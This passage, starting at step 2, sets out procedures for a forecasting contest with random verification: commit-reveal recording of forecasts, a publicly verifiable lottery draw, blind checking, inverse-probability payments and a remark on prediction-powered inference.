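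2. Record the forecasts. In the scheme that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, each forecaster first submits a code computed from their forecasts and a secret number. Once the deadline has passed, they reveal both, and anyone can confirm that they match the code. Nobody can copy another forecaster or change a forecast unnoticed. The organisers should require this before the draw, because someone who already knows which claims came up could refuse to reveal a bad set of forecasts.
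3. Draw in public. The organisers publish every claim's check probability and the program that will make the draw. They name in advance a source of random numbers that nobody controls, such as a national lottery on a particular date after forecasting closes. Anyone can then run the program with the winning numbers and get the same list. The organisers must use the first result, since redrawing until they like the list would change the probabilities.
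4. Check every claim on the list. The people or systems that run the checks should not see the forecasts. If a check turns out to be difficult, the organisers should not replace the claim with an easier one, because that would reduce the chance of a check for difficult claims and raise it for easy ones.
5. Pay and publish. The organisers divide each payment by the published check probability and release all the results, including unfinished checks.

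If the organisers want to check uncertain claims more often, they can set the probability of checking each claim after forecasters reveal their forecasts, but must do so before the lottery numbers come out. Prediction-powered inference assumes that forecasts don't depend on the results used to correct them. Recording forecasts before the draw helps meet this assumption, because forecasters can't use the result of a check that hasn't happened yet.
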